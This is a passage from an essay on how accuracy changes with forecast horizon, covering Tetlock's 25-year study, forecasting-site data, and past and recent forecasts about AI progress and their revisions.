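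Forecasters' errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. More frequent border changes don't fully explain this difference, because the base-rate score worsened by about 0.08 on both subjects between 5 and 25 years. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half that of the base-rate forecast, while the border forecasters' error was almost nine tenths of it.

Nuclear weapons may have been easier to forecast because people know more about what it takes to build a bomb than about what causes borders to change. One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think, based on the pattern of forecasts, that most of the nuclear experts reasoned like this and most of the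 others did not.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four simple questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts. Does the country have an active weapons program? Does it think its survival is at stake? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or offers of help make it stop?

### If history had gone differently

To see how much luck mattered, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain events had turned out differently. When they assumed that Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb between 2008 and 2022, the nuclear experts' lead grew slightly. When they assumed an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired the bomb, everyone's scores became much worse, but the experts stayed ahead. They also assumed, one case at a time, that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had become independent, and the border experts still had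 no significant advantage.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the non-experts gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If somebody had used one before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts (lower scores are better).

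The experts may have understood the danger better, or they may have been complacent and lucky. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding a nuclear attack for all 25 years.

For disasters like this, they recommend replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. Suppose one person gave a war a 1% chance, another gave it a 0.1% chance, and the war happened. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 6.9, so the second person would get a much larger penalty for having dismissed the danger.

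The forecasters also looked 50 and 100 years ahead. Over these longer periods the two groups nearly agreed, putting the chance of a nuclear attack at about 30% by 2047 and 40% by 2097. These estimates are therefore about the same whichever group has the better record.

### How forecasters stretched their estimates

The study also tested whether people raised their estimates sensibly as the period grew longer. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance in the first five years and expects the risk to stay constant, the cumulative-risk formula gives 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Adding up the risks would instead give 40% and 100%.

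On average, the forecasts for 10 and 25 years differed from the formula by about 8 percentage points and from simple addition by 10. Most people whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates too little. Nuclear experts followed the formula most closely, and Tetlock and colleagues see a link between this consistency and the experts' accuracy. The evidence for the link is weak, because experts overall did not follow the formula significantly more closely than non-experts. Departing from the formula can also be sensible for forecasters who expect the risk to change.

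The average of several people's forecasts scored better than a typical individual's forecast, and averaging helped most at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, a more elaborate method that tries to combine what different people know did best. At 25 years a plain average did slightly better, perhaps because the forecasts differed through random error rather than because the forecasters knew different things.

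Finally, Tetlock and colleagues extended the scores beyond 25 years by fitting a curve:

$$B(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

Here *B* is the Brier score at a horizon of *t* years, α is the horizon at which it reaches 0.5, and β controls how steeply it rises. If the curve passes through the nuclear experts' rounded scores of 0.02 at 5 years and 0.05 at 25, it reaches about 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100. For borders, Tetlock and colleagues project that forecasters will do no better than a constant forecast of 50% at horizons slightly longer than 50 years.

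These projections are based on three forecast horizons. Their baseline of always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, is also easy to beat. Always answering "no change" on nuclear weapons scored 0.12 at 25 years, a far better score. The projected curve eventually rises above 0.25, which any forecaster could avoid by answering 50%.

### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. Radical Skeptics believe that tiny events can send history off course, that nobody can measure these events well enough to predict this, and that nobody can tell whether things will later return to normal. They attribute any apparent long-range skill to luck. The paper cites Nassim Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth among the skeptics who have called such forecasting impossible. Moderate Meliorists also expect accuracy to decline, but they think stabilizing forces keep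 some things predictable for decades, depending on the subject, the period and the forecaster.

The 2024 results gave both sides something to use. Meliorists can point to the nuclear experts, and Skeptics can reply that the experts had no edge on borders. Each side can also explain away whatever doesn't suit it. A Skeptic can call a success a fluke, and a Meliorist can say that the researchers picked the wrong experts or gave them too little time. (The forecasters had spent about a minute on each country.)

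To prevent this, Tetlock and colleagues want the two camps to design studies together and state beforehand what results they expect. In their example, skeptics might expect the experts' lead over non-experts at horizons beyond five years to be zero standard deviations, give or take 0.1, while meliorists might expect 0.20, give or take 0.15.

The nuclear experts actually led by 0.40. If both expectations are normal curves, that lead is about 800 times as probable under the Meliorists' expectation as under the Skeptics'. On borders, the non-experts led by 0.08, which is about six times as probable under the Skeptics' expectation as under the Meliorists'. These figures show how such a bet would work, but they can't settle the dispute, because Tetlock and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results. The calculation also treats the measured leads as exact, although such small groups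 give imprecise estimates.

### Few events and favorable subjects

The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have some chance of being accurate. They had few forecasters, and most of the people they classed as experts had described themselves as experts.

The statistical test of the nuclear experts' lead also rests on very few events. It compares 126 combinations of country and period, but only three countries changed their nuclear status. A forecaster who was right about Pakistan got credit in several of those combinations. A Skeptic could say that the experts had only two good insights, one about South Asia and one about North Korea.

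The experts also led on the hard cases, so their advantage did not come only from ruling out easy ones such as Sweden. They led whether the researchers counted only the three new nuclear powers as hard cases, added Iran, or added Iraq, Syria and Libya as well. Scoring only the countries that got the bomb would favor anyone who gave every country a high probability, but the experts had also given lower probabilities to the countries that did not get it.

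The answer scale was another problem. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who believed that Turkey had a 4% chance of building a bomb had to answer 0 or 10%. If Turkey built no bomb, the choice made little difference to the Brier score, which would be 0 or 0.01. The coarse scale matters much more for rare disasters, where the difference between 4% and 0.04% could change what a government does.

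This evidence does not test forecasts of new technology. The experts had to predict which countries would acquire the atomic bomb, which had existed for 52 years by 1997. They knew how to build one, which countries had tried, and roughly how often those attempts succeeded. The equivalent question about solar paint would be which of 21 countries will start producing it after factories elsewhere have made it for half a century. A forecaster asking whether anyone will invent the paint has no such list of candidates and no comparable record to consult.

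Tetlock's other 25-year forecasts, which covered carbon dioxide emissions per person, famines, massacres and epidemics, could add to the evidence.

### Accuracy by horizon in shorter forecasts

Much larger collections of forecasts exist for horizons of a few months to a few years. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed from 2011 in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were about events a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters.

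A chart from the project, which Muehlhauser reproduces, shows how well people separated events that happened from events that didn't. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate then as at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but one year of data isn't enough to tell what happens after ten.

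Part of the improvement near the closing date may come from the passage of time rather than from better foresight. In an online discussion of Muehlhauser's chart, a commenter pointed out that many of the questions asked whether something would happen *by* a certain date. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an earthquake this year, equally likely at any time. A forecaster who says 30% in January has an expected Brier score of 0.21. By July, she either knows that the earthquake has happened or can lower her estimate to 16%. Her expected score is now 0.11, although she is no better at predicting earthquakes.

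Two public websites have data on somewhat longer forecasts. On PredictionBook anybody can post a prediction and anybody can judge it, while Metaculus has stricter rules and publishes a combined forecast from its users. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, scored 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook. The result is the opposite of what one would expect:

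| Time until the answer | Number of predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

Metaculus scores were slightly worse at longer horizons, rising from 0.151 for forecasts of less than a year to about 0.17 for the longest. Open Philanthropy found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy in its staff's forecasts about their grants, but only 13% of those forecasts had horizons of four years or more.

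It would be a mistake to conclude that the distant future is easier to predict. People ask different questions about next year than about the next decade. Imagine a website that has only two kinds of questions, about close elections and about borders:

| | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.20 (90 forecasts) | 0.25 (10 forecasts) |
| Borders | 0.02 (10 forecasts) | 0.04 (90 forecasts) |
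| All forecasts | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Forecasts of both elections and borders are worse at five years than at one. But five-year forecasts as a whole score three times better than one-year forecasts, because most five-year forecasts are about borders, which seldom change. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The real data seem to follow this pattern. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav compared all the forecasts on each site regardless of subject and found almost no correlation between horizon and error (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). But among forecasts on the same question, later ones were generally more accurate on both sites.

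niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can see before they do no better than chance. The answers ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years, depending on the comparison and the type of curve. Few of the forecasts looked more than five years ahead, so the data can't show which curve is right.

Dillon did find that events on both websites happened less often than people had predicted, and that the gap was larger for events further in the future. He suspects that people neglect base rates and hesitate to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years in which to happen. Tetlock's forecasters made the same mistake about nuclear weapons, overestimating the 25-year risk by 6 percentage points on average, but they underestimated the risk of border changes by 3 points. Lowering every long-range forecast by a fixed amount would therefore be unwise.

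### AI systems as forecasters

In 2019 Tetlock said algorithms had great difficulty with the political questions that IARPA tended to ask. AI systems have become much better forecasters since then, but contests between them and people mostly use questions that resolve within weeks or months. A good result in such a contest is evidence of short-range skill, as it was for the superforecasters.

A few researchers have compared AI forecasts at different horizons. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), two models trained for the task did worse at longer horizons, while a third, GLM-5.3, did better:

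| | Shorter horizons | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trained model | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Larger trained model | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

Higher scores are better here. If all three models faced the same tasks, easier questions at longer horizons can't be the whole explanation, because they should have helped every model. How quickly accuracy declines may depend on the forecaster as well as the subject.

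No current AI system has existed for ten years, so none has a long-range forecasting record. Researchers could try to get around this by training a model only on text from before 1997 and giving it the questions that Tetlock's forecasters answered that year. They would have to exclude every later document from the training data, since a single mention of Pakistan's 1998 tests would reveal an answer. Even then, they could judge the model on only two new nuclear powers and nine border changes.

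## Forecasts about AI that have come due

For almost 70 years, people have been predicting when AI will reach particular milestones, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The earliest forecasters looked ten or twenty years ahead. Most of the recent forecasts that anyone can check covered only one to five years, which is too short to count as long-range, but there are many of them, and they often included probabilities.

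### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, made four predictions about the next ten years. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; that a computer would write music that critics considered beautiful; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They based these predictions on the speed of recent research. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they announced them at a meeting of operations researchers and published them in 1958. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints the text.

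None of the four forecasts had clearly come true by 1967, but computers later did what Simon and Newell had predicted in chess and, arguably, in mathematics. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which took four times as long as they had allowed. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. A strict judge could say that the program proved the theorem but didn't discover it, since a person had thought of the conjecture.

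In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it, and even the most optimistic forecasters in 2026 think that milestone is yet to come.

Episodes like this gave AI a reputation for hype. Open Philanthropy (2016) traced many published predictions to their original sources to see whether today's forecasters should correct for that hype, and placed its peak between 1956 and 1973. The right size for the correction is hard to know because famous predictions are a poor sample, just as they are for flying machines.

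### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used a larger sample, 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions contradicted each other considerably, and the most common kind put AI 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that they could not tell experts' predictions from non-experts', or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

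AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the finding about experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The main clue was that their public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes the evidence that experts know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive, but it doesn't show that they know more.

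A long run of failed predictions shows that forecasters had little idea when AI would arrive, but it is weak evidence that AI is still far off. Suppose somebody had predicted AI in twenty years' time every year since 1960, and it arrives in 2030. The first 50 predictions would all be wrong, and the one from 2010 would be exactly right. So the preference for 15 to 25 years doesn't prove that AI is always twenty years away, although it is often taken as proof.

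### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach researchers who would never publish a prediction. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist by 2040 to 2050.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and her colleagues set a harder standard. Machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers told respondents to assume that science would continue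 without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

Another team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of such a machine:

| Survey | What the machine must do | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
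| Grace's team, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Reach human level | 2060 |
| Grace's team, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Grace's team, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

The date hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years closer in one, just after ChatGPT came out. The 2019 team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the 2019 respondents expected many separate milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. The 2023 survey has a similar mismatch, since the general date moved by 13 years but the expected dates for 32 particular tasks moved by an average of only one year.

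Question wording matters more than any of these shifts. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance after a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The researchers don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

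They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. But an occupation is presumably made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and respondents as a group can't have meant both dates literally. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

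The surveys still show that most AI researchers took the possibility seriously and disagreed widely about the date. But a ten-year shift between rounds is smaller than the difference a change of wording can make.

### Mathematics, ahead of schedule

The questions about particular tasks are easier to check. In 2016 respondents expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, so the predicted dates for language tasks were only a few years too late.

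The respondents' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. In 2023 they expected it to take 22 years before an AI that could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals was feasible, and 27 years for one that could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar award. Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" as something one of the best-funded laboratories could do within a year if it chose to.

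It took three years. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day, according to its own *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),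 Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so by a strict standard the proof might not count as the AI's own. But Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

More recent answers were no more accurate. According to Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for such a problem when Grace's team asked again in December 2024. That is a few years later than the 2023 answer implied, although the two figures may summarize the responses differently. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict what happened, but Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

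If the yearly chance of success were constant, a median forecast of 27 years would imply about a 7% chance of success within three years, so one such surprise would prove little. However, theorem proving also arrived about two decades early, and other groups of forecasters made the same mistake about mathematics. The same advances in AI caused all these surprises, so they are closer to one large error than to many separate ones.

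### Experts against superforecasters

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally in mixed teams. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

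Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), the institute's median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Months of debate barely narrowed this eightfold gap.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

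| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If superforecasters were well calibrated, events they gave a 2.3% chance, such as the Olympiad result, would happen about once in 43 times. The experts did better on all four questions, but the results surprised them too.

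On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts on AI and on climate were different people, but both groups of experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

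Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat "nothing changes", but it did not beat "the trend continues".

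### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their level of worry about the year 2100 were all close to zero. Near-term accuracy therefore did not help show whose long-term forecasts to trust, which the institute had hoped it would.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a survey of forecasts for 2025. People who expected human-level AI soon predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it much later. The two groups could agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether progress would later speed up, or how it would affect the world.

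Three years may also be too short for forecasting skill to show. Thirty-eight questions are few, and a single surprise, such as the success of large language models, affects several of them. A lack of correlation in such data therefore doesn't prove that good short-range forecasters have no advantage at long range. But nobody can currently use a three-year record to pick the right estimate for 2100.

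The long-range estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that the institute asked about the probability of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some other events, gave a figure of roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller. That difference is far larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

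### Too slow, but not always

The institute has since set up a regular panel, whose members have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median expert forecast that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

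In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time the task would take a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April. By then the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts, with eight-hour tasks in 2028 rather than 2030.

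Todd also scored his own forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual figures were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks AI company leaders came closest overall, if one reads their "six months" as six to 18 months.

Other recent forecasts overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only the one about the Olympiad had come true. The failed predictions included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. Careful forecasters made the same mistake, though. Respondents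 to the 2025 survey expected AI to score 88% on a test of fixing real software bugs by the end of that year, and the best system scored 81%. But they predicted only about half of what the leading AI companies earned. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they also overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

### Kokotajlo's first scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He accepts in an interview with Collier (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026) that such a detailed story was bound to be wrong in places.

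*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divides the first three years of the story into 35 predictions:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78% to 50% and then 44%. A decline is what one would expect, but there are too few predictions a year for its exact rate to mean much. The evaluator spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition, so another judge might well have produced different totals.

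Kokotajlo's best predictions were about the direction of AI development. He foresaw that companies would train models to chat, then to work through problems in writing, and then to act as agents that browse the web and call on other agents. He predicted capable agents in 2025 and useful assistants in 2026, and both arrived at about those times. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be, and had been somewhat lucky with the years.

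Many of the specific events around that trend went differently:

| Kokotajlo's story | What happened |
|---|---|
| Companies build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | They trained them on coding, mathematics and web research |
| The United States restricts chip sales to China in 2024 | It did so in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse |
| Political groups move to separate internets by 2026, driven by AI propaganda and censorship | They mostly did not |
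| Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots in 2026 | More than a billion do |

The failure on propaganda is the most instructive because it wasn't a matter of timing. Kokotajlo understood what the technology could do but misjudged how companies and political parties would use it, though he still thinks the effect of AI propaganda might be larger than anyone can see. Wise found the same weakness in American predictions made before 1940, which were more accurate about technological changes than about their effects.

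Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the 2021 story with the line "He got it all right", then lists several of these misses. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had just written a new scenario with Kokotajlo, so he was not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo's record is also the one people remember, and without knowing how many other scenarios written in 2021 failed, we can't tell how much of his success was skill. Still, a lucky guesser would be unlikely to get several successive stages of a technology in the right order and at roughly the right time.

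### AI 2027

In the new scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, then speeds up AI research enough to produce superhuman systems by the end of that year. In one of the scenario's two endings, humanity loses control of them.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but they gave later dates for when it would be 50% likely to have happened. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 45% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives the event only a 30% chance of happening by the end of that year, and the total passes 50% only in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's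 *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose a detailed story, though vaguer claims are more likely to be true, because it gives people specific hypotheses to test.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the scenario with what had happened. They estimated that quantities such as test scores, revenue and computing power were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario would take roughly 18 months. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, put it at 70 to 90%.

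As with Kurzweil's record, the result depends on how one counts. In the February assessment, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%, because almost half of the predictions were about computing power. For the August figure, the authors dropped some older predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, where progress had been slow. They had also made a mistake in a graph of how quickly AI would manage longer programming tasks. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the faulty graph predicted, and 104% as fast as a corrected one predicted.

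The sharpest disagreement is over how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the scenario. Reality was far behind on this measure, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, one of them told a critic that this revision explained most of the low score. The reply is reasonable, but it means that in April 2025 they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

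Again, the scenario was more accurate about the general direction than about specific events. Coding agents spread, AI began to help with AI research, and revenue grew faster than in the scenario. According to Todd, the leading company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario. But the authors had expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, and by early 2026 they estimated the real lead at two months at most. The scenario also had China's government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which the authors now count as a miss.

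### The authors change their minds

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts several times. One milestone they track is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

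FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the original model in 2025 and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. FutureSearch says the model's authors gradually moved toward its view during 2025, then abruptly moved back in early 2026. Its forecasters had found the scenario farfetched but came to think that many of the scenario's specific predictions were close to reality.

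The largest revision came in November 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They all now expect that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

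If METR's estimate is right, the old model missed badly at a very short horizon. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration. At 1.3, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the old model would look much less wrong. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and could not say with confidence why their model had failed.

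In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and points out that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can dramatically shift the dates when it reaches a given point.

Forecasters should revise their forecasts as new evidence arrives. But when a forecaster's median date shifts by a year or more every few months, their range for that date should span several years, and readers should not treat the latest median as final.

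### Errors in both directions

Simon expected too much from AI, and most forecasters in the 2020s expected too little, so no fixed correction, up or down, would have worked in both periods. A forecaster who responded to Simon's failed predictions by discounting bold claims about AI would have done badly on the Olympiad question. Believing every bold claim because of the Olympiad result would also have been a mistake, since it would have meant trusting the predictions about radiologists.

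Collier and Kokotajlo draw different lessons from this. Kokotajlo says that "sensible moderates" have repeatedly been wrong about AI over the past decade. Collier accepts that, but replies that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an Industrial Revolution. A forecast of no drastic change is usually right, but the few times it is wrong are when the most is at stake.

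The next large batch of answers from the tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have the better Brier score, 0.83 against 0.98, but we won't be able to infer from this whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is nearer to 3% or to 0.38%, because that depends on how people use such systems and whether they can control them.

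Even in 2100, there will be little evidence about which group's estimate was better. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be able to score the forecasts. The experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so they gave humanity a 97% and a 99.6% chance of avoiding it. Survival would therefore favor the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

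## What unreliable forecasts imply for decisions

Governments and donors have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe long before anyone can learn which forecasters were right. How well people can predict an event is a poor guide to whether they should plan for it. A homeowner should buy a smoke alarm even though she can't predict a fire in her kitchen. Nobody can do anything about an eclipse, which astronomers can predict to the second. This counts against Pinker's advice not to plan for centuries ahead on the grounds that nobody can say what those centuries will bring.

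Suppose a homeowner can buy a €20 alarm that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing €100,000 of damage. Its expected value is €100, so it is worth buying even though she is 99.9% sure she will never need it. She doesn't need a confident forecast, but she does need a rough idea of how much the alarm changes the odds, and in which direction. This is much harder to know for effects that are centuries away.

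### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Expected value gives strange results when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. In the Quillette interview, Pinker complains that longtermists do this without adjusting for their ignorance of the distant future, and he calls the method "a recipe for believing in anything." He thinks it leads people to worry more about rogue AI than about famines, and to favor paying for bunkers or spaceships that might save a remnant of humanity.

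The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has made a calculation of this kind. He takes an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right, for an expected 10⁴⁸ people. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 part in 10²⁰ is then worth 10²⁸ lives. Nobody could measure so small a change. If a critic showed that it was a trillion times smaller, the answer would still be 10¹⁶ lives, about 100,000 times as many people as have ever lived. Evidence hardly affects the conclusion of such a calculation, so Pinker's objection to it is a good one.

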